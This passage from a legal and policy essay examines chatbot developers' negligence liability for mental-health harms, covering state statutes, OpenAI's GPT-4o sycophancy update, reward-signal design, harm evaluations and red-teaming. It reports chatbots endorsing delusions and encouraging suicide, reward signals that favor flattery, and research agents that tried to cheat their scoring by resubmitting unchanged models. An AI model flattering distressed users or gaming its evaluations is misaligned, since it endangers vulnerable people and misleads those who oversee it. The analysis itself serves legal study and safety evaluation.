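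NIST's July 2024 supplement on generative AI is more useful to a plaintiff. Its list of risks includes users becoming emotionally entangled with a system or wrongly treating it as human. NIST published the supplement about two months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, so it is relevant only to OpenAI's later decisions to keep running and updating the model.

The NIST documents already have some legal force in Texas. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI systems with the intent of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. A company that finds a violation through its own testing or review has a defense if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar recognized framework. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a negligence plaintiff would rarely allege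 that a developer *intended* its chatbot to encourage suicide.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is also voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. For the most capable models, the code asks developers to assess serious risks, including harmful manipulation, before release and to track and report serious incidents.

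An American plaintiff could use the code to show that a precaution was feasible. If OpenAI follows a testing procedure to satisfy European regulators, it can't easily claim that the procedure would have been impossible for the same model in California. But the code mainly addresses large-scale dangers, and OpenAI could fairly object that a commitment to European regulators does not define what it owes one user in San Francisco.

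### When a company's own commitments bind it

A developer can also create a standard for itself. Gringras relied on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a version of negligent undertaking, the doctrine that covers people who volunteer to help someone and do it carelessly. Under section 324A, someone who carelessly performs a protective task for another person or company can be liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk, if they took over a duty that person or company already owed to the victim, or if someone relied on them to do the job.

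Michael Lines's lawyers use this doctrine against Sam Altman personally. Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, became convinced in early 2025 that he was Jesus Christ. According to Tech Justice Law, GPT-4o encouraged the belief for weeks, and when he expressed a wish to "come home" to God on March 28, it replied, "Then come." He took an overdose that day. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had assigned teams to make GPT-4o safe, but that Altman took over their work so that OpenAI could release the model a day before a competitor's. He then allegedly ordered them to finish in days work that would normally have taken months.

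Altman can respond that deciding when to release a product is part of a chief executive's job and does not make him personally responsible for the company's duty to its users. He has some support in the complaint, where the lawyers allege in the negligent-undertaking claim that nobody expected him to be substantially responsible for the safety work, though earlier they say he "personally directed" OpenAI's safety policies.

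The same doctrine could apply to a company's published promises, if they are specific. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicone for the company that made the implants. The California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical had not taken on a duty to ensure that the implants were safe by doing this research. Similarly, a developer's statement that it cares about safety probably commits it to very little. A promise to alert parents when a child talks about suicide is much more definite, and a parent may stop checking the child's phone because of it.

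*Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) tested a promise of this kind. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. A Yahoo employee told her the company would take care of it, but nothing happened for about two months. A federal appeals court dismissed her negligent-undertaking claim because Section 230 protected Yahoo from liability for what the boyfriend had posted, but the court let her pursue a separate claim based on the promise itself. A chatbot developer that broke such a promise would probably have less protection than Yahoo, since the harmful messages would come from its own model.

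Jurors can usually consider a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of carelessness, even when those rules create no legal duty. A breach of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, could be used this way. Courts do not treat such rules as conclusive. If they did, a company that set itself high standards would be worse off than one that set none.

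### Statutes that specify precautions

Several state laws now require developers to take specific steps. California and New York have each passed one law on companion chatbots and another on the most advanced models.

| Law | In force | Main requirements | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | A protocol for conversations about suicide, disclosure that the chatbot is not human, protections for minors | Anyone injured by a violation |
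| New York's AI companion law | November 5, 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal messages, regular reminders that the chatbot is not human | Attorney general |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A published safety framework for catastrophic risks, reports of critical incidents | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Attorney general |

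The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is the most important of these for individual users. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition because, besides helping with tasks such as spreadsheets, it remembers users and talks to them about personal matters such as breakups.

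The duties apply to the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in California. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT. If a startup builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, the startup is the operator, and OpenAI would generally have no duties under this law for that app.

An operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. If the operator *knows* a user is a minor, it must also by default remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report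 to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Anyone who suffers an actual injury because of a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right drew attention because the damages could be large. New York's AI companion law creates no such right, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

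SB 243 requires an operator to have a protocol but gives little guidance on how well it must work. An app that shows a helpline number whenever someone types "suicide" might comply, even if it misses people who write that they want to "come home" to God. New York's requirement of "reasonable efforts" gives a court more room to consider how well the protocol works.

California has since gone further for children with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Operators must also assess the risks to children every year and undergo an independent audit, though the audit reports stay confidential (GovBuddy,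 *SB 1119*, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill. Days before it passed, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman tried to lobby Gavin Newsom*).

SB 53 and the RAISE Act will rarely help an injured user, because they cover catastrophes. SB 53 defines these as incidents, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The penalty gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to promise less in them.

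California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It requires no precautions, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that other people were at fault.

### What violating or obeying a statute proves

A plaintiff can sometimes use a statute to prove breach without debate about what a reasonable company would have done. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit and killed a man who was driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required. Judge Cardozo held that leaving off the lights without an excuse was negligence in itself, a rule lawyers call negligence per se. The legislature has already decided that the precaution is worth taking, so a jury does not need to weigh it again.

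In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence under section 669 of the Evidence Code. The plaintiff has to show that:

- the defendant violated a statute or regulation;
- the violation caused the injury;
- the statute was designed to prevent that kind of injury; and
- the victim belonged to the group it was designed to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

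SB 243 fits these conditions well. If a companion app had no suicide protocol and a suicidal user in California died in 2026, the app's operator would struggle to deny breach. The family would still have to prove that a referral would probably have saved the user. The law came too late for most of the pending suits, because the deaths happened in 2025 or earlier.

Lines's lawyers rely on two other California statutes. One forbids practicing medicine without a license, and the other, section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids AI systems to imply that their advice comes from a licensed professional. Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT violated both by advising Lines about nerve pain and medication.

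This claim looks weak. According to the complaint itself, section 4999.9 took effect in January 2026, nine months after Lines's suicide attempt. The medical licensing law was in force at the time, but courts have sometimes refused to infer carelessness from the lack of a license. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical license treated a woman who then became paralyzed. New York's highest court held that she had to prove he treated her unskillfully, because his lack of a license had not injured her. Lines also has to connect advice about nerve pain to a suicide attempt that, by his own account, grew out of a religious delusion.

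Obeying a statute does not prove that a defendant was careful. A driver who stays within the speed limit can still be negligent in thick fog. Legislatures usually set a minimum, and they can't anticipate every danger. Choi expects courts to treat compliance with AI standards in the same way, as persuasive evidence but not automatic proof. Section 22606 of SB 243 preserves an operator's duties under all other laws, so an operator whose chatbot displayed a helpline and then went on encouraging the user's plans could satisfy SB 243 and still lose a negligence case.

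### The attorneys general's demands

In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before releasing a model, to let outside experts evaluate models and publish their findings, and to make named executives responsible for the results. They also asked for procedures to recall a dangerous model and notify users exposed to harmful outputs. The companies had until January 16, 2026, to commit to these steps.

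The letter is not legally binding, since attorneys general enforce statutes and cannot create new duties by writing to companies. It also does not show that the measures would work. To notify users who received delusional outputs, for example, a company would need a way to detect those outputs, and it might send many of the notices to people who were only writing science fiction.

In a negligence case, the letter matters mostly as evidence of notice. After receiving it, none of the 13 companies could plausibly argue that it had never heard that a chatbot might reinforce delusions. The plaintiff's lawyers would also ask why a company had considered and rejected any of the proposed steps.

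### Proposals to change the standard

Some proposals would give developers a safe harbor, meaning they could not be held liable if they took specified steps. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since 2018. A company that follows a recognized security framework, such as NIST's, has a defense if it is sued over a data breach. Developers would gain certainty, and smaller ones would know what to do. But if the required steps were as general as NIST's framework, a developer might gain immunity for paperwork that protected nobody. The steps could also become outdated within months.

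In April 2026, OpenAI backed a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer warned in testimony against a "patchwork" of state rules, and that the bill would stop applying if Congress passed an overlapping law. A federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish certain information about those models. Neither proposal is aimed at suits like those over the deaths of Alice Carrier and Stein-Erik Soelberg, who were ordinary users and did not die in the kind of catastrophe the state bill covers.

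Other proposals would make developers liable more often. California's AB 1064 would have banned companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. No current language model could reliably meet that standard, because a determined user can nearly always make one misbehave. DLA Piper (2025) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because it might have amounted to a ban on children using conversational bots. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law, as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does with software. The Act would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which could matter more to the current plaintiffs than any change in the standard of care.

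Congress could also override, or preempt, state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

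Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a federal duty of care, requiring the most advanced developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

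Whether either proposal would stop negligence suits depends on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman died after falling from a boat and being struck by its propeller. The Supreme Court let her husband sue the engine's maker for not fitting a propeller guard, even though a federal statute barred states from enforcing their own "law or regulation" on boat safety. The Court read those words as covering statutes and regulations but not ordinary tort law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), by contrast, a federal statute barred states from imposing different "requirements" on medical devices, and the Court held that this blocked negligence claims over a heart catheter that regulators had approved.

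The House draft's reference to laws "targeting" AI development looks closer to the wording in *Sprietsma*. Negligence law applies to barges and bathroom taps as well as chatbots, so it does not target AI. A bill that preempted state "requirements" for AI models would threaten the families' cases much more. If the bill's own duty of care covered only catastrophes, a user harmed by a chatbot could lose the state claim and get nothing in its place.

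## Reasonable care in training

Statutes such as SB 243 require operators to have a protocol for suicidal users, but they leave developers to decide how to train the model. A plaintiff who blames the training will usually have to rely on ordinary negligence and identify a training choice that a careful developer would have made differently.

### The choices that shape a model's behavior

Filtering the training data works best against harmful information. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that the company uses classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to reduce harmful material such as sexual content involving children. A developer could also filter out pages that compare methods of suicide. But filtering can't do much about flattery, because a reply that agrees with a deluded user consists of ordinary, friendly sentences. Filtering out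 all writing about suicide would probably also make a model worse at noticing when a user hints at it.

Sample conversations give the developer more control. When OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in 2025, it asked clinicians to write ideal replies to users in distress. In an example of the improved replies that OpenAI published, a user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model answers that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests talking to a professional or a friend. It also reassures the user that they are not "crazy", which is similar to one of the replies that Soelberg's estate complains about, but the retrained model rejects the delusion as well. If a developer's sample replies contained only the reassurance, the model would learn to agree with users' delusions.

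Mistakes in scoring the model's answers are harder to spot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several scores, called reward signals. They reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's written rules, and is liked by users.

An invented example shows how a combination of signals can end up rewarding flattery. A user writes that he has stopped taking his medication and feels enlightened. A cautious reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

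Cautious: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.8 − 0.5*w*

Flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* is above one third. Suppose the developer is considering two changes, each of which would shift 20% of the weight to something that favors agreeable replies in this way. With either change alone, the cautious reply still scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.58, but with both, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.60. A developer that tested the changes only one at a time would miss this problem.

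### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

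A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, so using the thumbs data was not careless in itself. But eighteen months earlier Sharma and colleagues had linked human ratings to sycophancy, and OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". With that knowledge, a reasonable developer would have asked whether the new signal rewarded flattery and checked the combined model for it.

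When OpenAI tested the combined model, the automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. But none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release covered questions about suicide and health, but focused on malicious users.

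This omission is probably the plaintiffs' best point about the update. Researchers had already published tests for sycophancy, and OpenAI was adding its own to the release process within days of withdrawing the update, so testing for it can't have been a large burden.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. A newsletter article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, reports that the testers had been told to focus on tone and style. That would reflect worse on OpenAI, but the company did not say so in either of its accounts.

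OpenAI had to weigh good test results against its testers' vague unease about the update. It released the update, and afterwards called this "the wrong call". Jurors should not hold that hindsight against it, and a company that stopped every release because a tester felt uneasy would release very little. Still, the A/B test could not have resolved the testers' doubt, because it measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. Waiting would also have done little harm, because the previous version of GPT-4o worked. OpenAI could have kept it for another week or two while the testers worked out what was bothering them.

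The company handled the withdrawal better. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even this short episode reached many people, and a slower release would have reached fewer.

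OpenAI then promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even if it couldn't measure them perfectly. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities. Such a choice may suit most people, but someone with delusions might well pick the most agreeable personality.

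The update was live for only about five days, so it is of limited use as evidence to the families suing OpenAI. Michael Lines took his overdose almost four weeks before it, and Alice Carrier died more than two months after it. The families' lawyers have to prove that GPT-4o was dangerous in its ordinary form, which OpenAI restored. The episode helps them mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew by May 2025 and what its release tests could not detect.

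### Written rules for users at risk

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is in effect a design specification, because the company rewards answers partly for following it. The October 27 version ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override root rules. Companies that build on the model can override some of the lower rules, users can override others, and even hints in the conversation can override guidelines.

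The rank of a rule can therefore matter as much as its wording. If a rule against fostering dependence were only a guideline, a lonely user could override it by treating the chatbot as a girlfriend. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI made it a root rule that October, in a new section on supporting users' ties to other people. It also extended the self-harm section to cover delusions and mania, so that a model should acknowledge a user's feelings without endorsing the belief behind them. In December it added rules for users aged 13 to 17, under which a model should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult when there are credible signs of danger.

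Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on explaining reasons than on ranking rules. Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term well-being, and not to flatter them or encourage unhealthy reliance. A company that builds on Claude can restrict the topics Claude discusses, but can't stop it from pointing users to emergency services when a life is at risk. Users can have Claude stop suggesting professional help, but only if they show no signs of risk. A plaintiff could more easily prove that a model broke one of these specific rules than that it failed to care enough about a user's well-being.

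A written rule does not prove that the developer succeeded in training the model to follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, and again in October, that its models did not yet fully reflect the document.

Plaintiffs can also point to changes in a developer's rules for its model. In an amended complaint in October 2025, Adam Raine's parents alleged that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules on suicide before their son died. They allege that OpenAI's early guidelines required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, that in May 2024 OpenAI told it not to end such conversations, and that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take care instead. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the February revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions" that kept guardrails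 against real harm.

The decision to keep talking is defensible on its own. A suicidal person who gets a flat refusal may feel rejected, and in the aircraft example the retrained model also invites the user to keep talking. The parents have a better argument that OpenAI should have trained and tested its model for conversations about suicide before having it stay in them. That includes very long conversations, where, as OpenAI later admitted, its safeguards could weaken.

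Because OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Model Spec, plaintiffs have a record of these decisions that they would otherwise need discovery to obtain.

### Whether safer training was feasible

A plaintiff who blames the training has to show that better training was possible. OpenAI has supplied some of the evidence itself. On October 3, 2025, it replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version that it had retrained with help from more than 170 clinicians. They wrote sample replies, rated the model's answers and advised on detailed guides to good and bad responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with that of August 15 on difficult conversations:

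| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, August version | Acceptable replies, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The first two rows probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly, and another model graded the replies. The gains were smaller but more believable when OpenAI had clinicians compare the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies in conversations about delusions and other severe symptoms, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance, and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed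 with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a developer should not be liable merely for choosing one side of a real professional disagreement, though few clinicians would defend telling a user that crisis lines are dangerous.

The retraining seems to have had only minor drawbacks. On a test of factual questions, the model's rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI published no count of needless refusals with these results, but it has since reported one for a later model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones, and that it did significantly better in conversations where no single message revealed that the user was at risk.

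Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, though they can use them to prove that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes that. California has a similar rule, but its courts don't apply it to strict product liability claims. Alice Carrier died in July, before the October retraining, so her family faces limits on using the retraining as evidence. The rule would not stop the family of the 15-year-old who used ChatGPT in the spring of 2026, after the retraining, from using it.

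Carrier's family would also have to show that OpenAI could have done the work sooner. The company wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which may explain why it started late. But it had named emotional reliance as a risk in August 2024, and asking clinicians to write sample replies required no new technology.

In 2023, before GPT-4o came out, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google published a technique that reduced sycophancy with a short round of extra training on artificial examples in which the right answer did not depend on the user's opinion. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far AI agents could advance such methods by themselves. They chose ten bad behaviors that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception and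 sycophancy, and defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and used the score to plan the next attempt. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one graphics processor, and the agents had up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

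Anthropic reports that the agents reduced all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, who had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy built on Wei's, by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But sycophancy was fairly hard to reduce, and in two additional runs the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

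Chen and colleagues put the cost of each agent at $4 an hour, so a full search cost less than $1,000, excluding graphics processors. Retraining a flagship model costs far more, but they also have some evidence on retraining one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. The agent had been working to improve its score on the same automated audit, so the comparison may overstate how well it did.

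These agents did not exist in 2025, so the study does not show what OpenAI could have done then. Its ten problems also did not include encouraging self-harm or reinforcing a delusion over several months. But the study will make it harder for a developer to argue in future cases that looking for a fix would have been too expensive. A developer that uses such agents will have to supervise them, because the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

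### Care with every new version

Before training begins, a developer should write down the harms it is worried about in enough detail to test for them. For example, "the user has stopped taking medication and wants to be congratulated" is specific enough, but "unsafe mental health content" is too vague. Chen's agents could improve only what they had a test for, and the same is largely true of human engineers.

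The developer can then check each reward signal against that list before using it. It could write a few hundred pairs of replies, one honest and one flattering, and count how often the signal scores the flattering one higher. This would take a small team a few days, and could have revealed the problem with the thumbs data before OpenAI trained on it.

A developer should also keep the previous version ready to restore. OpenAI restored one again in June 2025, when it withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after release because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. But the old version can be more dangerous than the new one. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, more than three months after publishing the clinicians' finding that it gave worse replies than its successor. In the meantime, the company reduced the risk by routing sensitive conversations to newer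 models.

Developers need to test every update against the whole list, because an update can accidentally undo an earlier improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025 as a more conversational model, did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance. GPT-5.2 did better on both a month later, but its Instant version refused fewer requests for sexual text, so OpenAI had to add other safeguards.

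In August 2026, OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had done significantly worse than the previous default model in simulated conversations about self-harm, as its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) discloses. The company went ahead because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. Yet in May 2025 it had committed to block releases based on indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If someone harmed by the update sued, their lawyers would show jurors both the 2025 commitment and the 2026 disclosure.

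OpenAI could answer that its simulations are deliberately extreme, and that the 2025 trial measured whether users liked the model, whereas the 2026 trials looked directly for harmful replies. But when it released GPT-5.1, it warned that such trials give very uncertain results because bad replies are so rare. Its better defense is that the new model made about 60% fewer factual errors, including on difficult medical questions, so holding it back would also have left some users worse off. For that defense, OpenAI would need to show that it compared the two risks before the release, and that it could not have kept the medical improvement while fixing the replies about self-harm.

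## Reasonable care in testing before release

A developer has to test a model to find out how it will answer a suicidal user after 300 messages, because the developer can't tell this from its training plans. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with asbestosis sued the companies that made the material he worked with. A federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and must test its products, with more testing for greater dangers. On that reasoning, not knowing about a harm doesn't excuse a developer that never tested for it.

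The large developers test their models, so a lawsuit is more likely to depend on which tests a careful developer would have run. OpenAI, for instance, tested its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but not for sycophancy. Four studies from 2026 illustrate other problems that a developer's tests can miss.

### How a harm evaluation works

A harm evaluation is a repeatable test of how often a model behaves in a specified harmful way. The developer first chooses a behavior that someone could recognize in a transcript, such as dropping the subject of outside help as soon as a suicidal user declines it.

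The developer then needs conversations in which the harm could happen, and a random sample of ordinary use contains too few. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a developer would have to read about 10,000 messages to find one. The developer can instead ask clinicians to write conversations, use chat logs donated by people who were harmed, or have another language model play the user.

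The developer runs the model on each conversation, preferably several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same message. The developer then scores the replies against a rubric, a list of things a good reply should or should not do.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a good rubric takes. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria. Usually, a language model drafted the list from a clinician's notes, and the clinician then rewrote most of it. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20, and a reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria on the list.

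Suppose a rubric gives 20 points for recognizing that the user is suicidal, 15 for asking whether they have the means at hand, 10 for naming a crisis line and 5 for not lecturing. A reply that does everything except ask about the means scores 35 out of 50, or 70%.

Having clinicians read every reply is impractical for most developers, so they usually have another language model apply the rubric. Clinicians then independently score a sample to check how often that model is wrong. Rein and colleagues used three models that decided by majority vote, and had three clinicians score replies to 75 of the conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models' kappa with each clinician averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. This suggests that the models' scores are usable,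 but not that the models are better clinicians, since a majority vote smooths out individual errors.

Before looking at the results, the developer should write down which scores would stop the release, because once it has a result and a launch date, almost any score can look good enough. The pass mark should depend on the harm. A developer might hold back a model that helped even one test user plan a suicide, but accept a few replies that left out a helpline number if the new version did no worse than the one it replaces.

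Rein and colleagues tested 25 models. The best model earned 88.4% of the available weight and the median model 71.4%. The median model nearly always avoided harmful content (94.5%) and moralizing (98.2%), but it met only 70.3% of the criteria for directing users to help and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one of the clinicians' criteria for directing the user to help.

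That figure sounds worse than it is. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, though often a generic one. The other 5.5% offered none, or about 2% of conversations in which a model recognized the crisis. Jurors would probably care much more about a reply that offered no route to help than about one that lacked a single item on a long list. A developer that counts only harmful statements will miss both, so its tests also need to score omissions.

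### What red-teaming adds

A harm evaluation covers only the failures that somebody thought of. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model behave harmfully and adapt their approach to its responses, so they can find failures that nobody anticipated.

Trained testers working with Rein and colleagues held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model, and recorded at least one violation in 18. The model was sycophantic in 15 conversations, fostered emotional dependence in 10 and reinforced psychosis in 10. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, these numbers don't show how often ordinary users would encounter such failures.

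Developers also automate adversarial testing. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it used attacking programs that could adjust their strategy after each answer, and it counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt in a series. This standard is demanding because even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of working, a model has a 37% chance of withstanding 100 of them.

Testers who try to get around a model's safeguards imitate people who want forbidden help. A distressed user usually isn't trying to defeat them, but may ask for reassurance fifty times, tell the chatbot that nobody else understands, or get angry when it mentions a doctor. A careful developer would have some testers play users like that, ideally with a clinician's advice. It can then turn each failure they find into a permanent test for later models, as OpenAI does with known jailbreaks (prompts that get around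 a model's refusals).

### Long conversations

Most of the conversations in DistressBench have three user messages or fewer. Stein-Erik Soelberg spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested models on chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm from using chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages. At every user message in a stretch, they gave the tested model the conversation up to that point and recorded its reply. They then returned to the original log for the next message, so the tested model's replies never influenced what the user wrote. Another model checked the replies for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

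In the parts of conversations where the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion, GPT-4o did so again in 36.7% of its replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.3% and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. Grok 4.20, a much newer model than GPT-4o, did so in 62.3%. A plaintiff suing over a conversation in late 2026 could use GPT-5.4's score as evidence that a developer can largely avoid this harm.

Moore and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 an additional 350 messages from earlier in the conversation. Among replies that came after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

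The percentages don't measure what share of suicidal users GPT-5.4 failed, because the scoring covers every reply in a stretch, and a chatbot that has just discouraged self-harm need not do it again in the next message. The test also used only 40 stretches, from six people. The two figures partly describe different conversations, since the higher one comes only from conversations that had 350 earlier messages to add.

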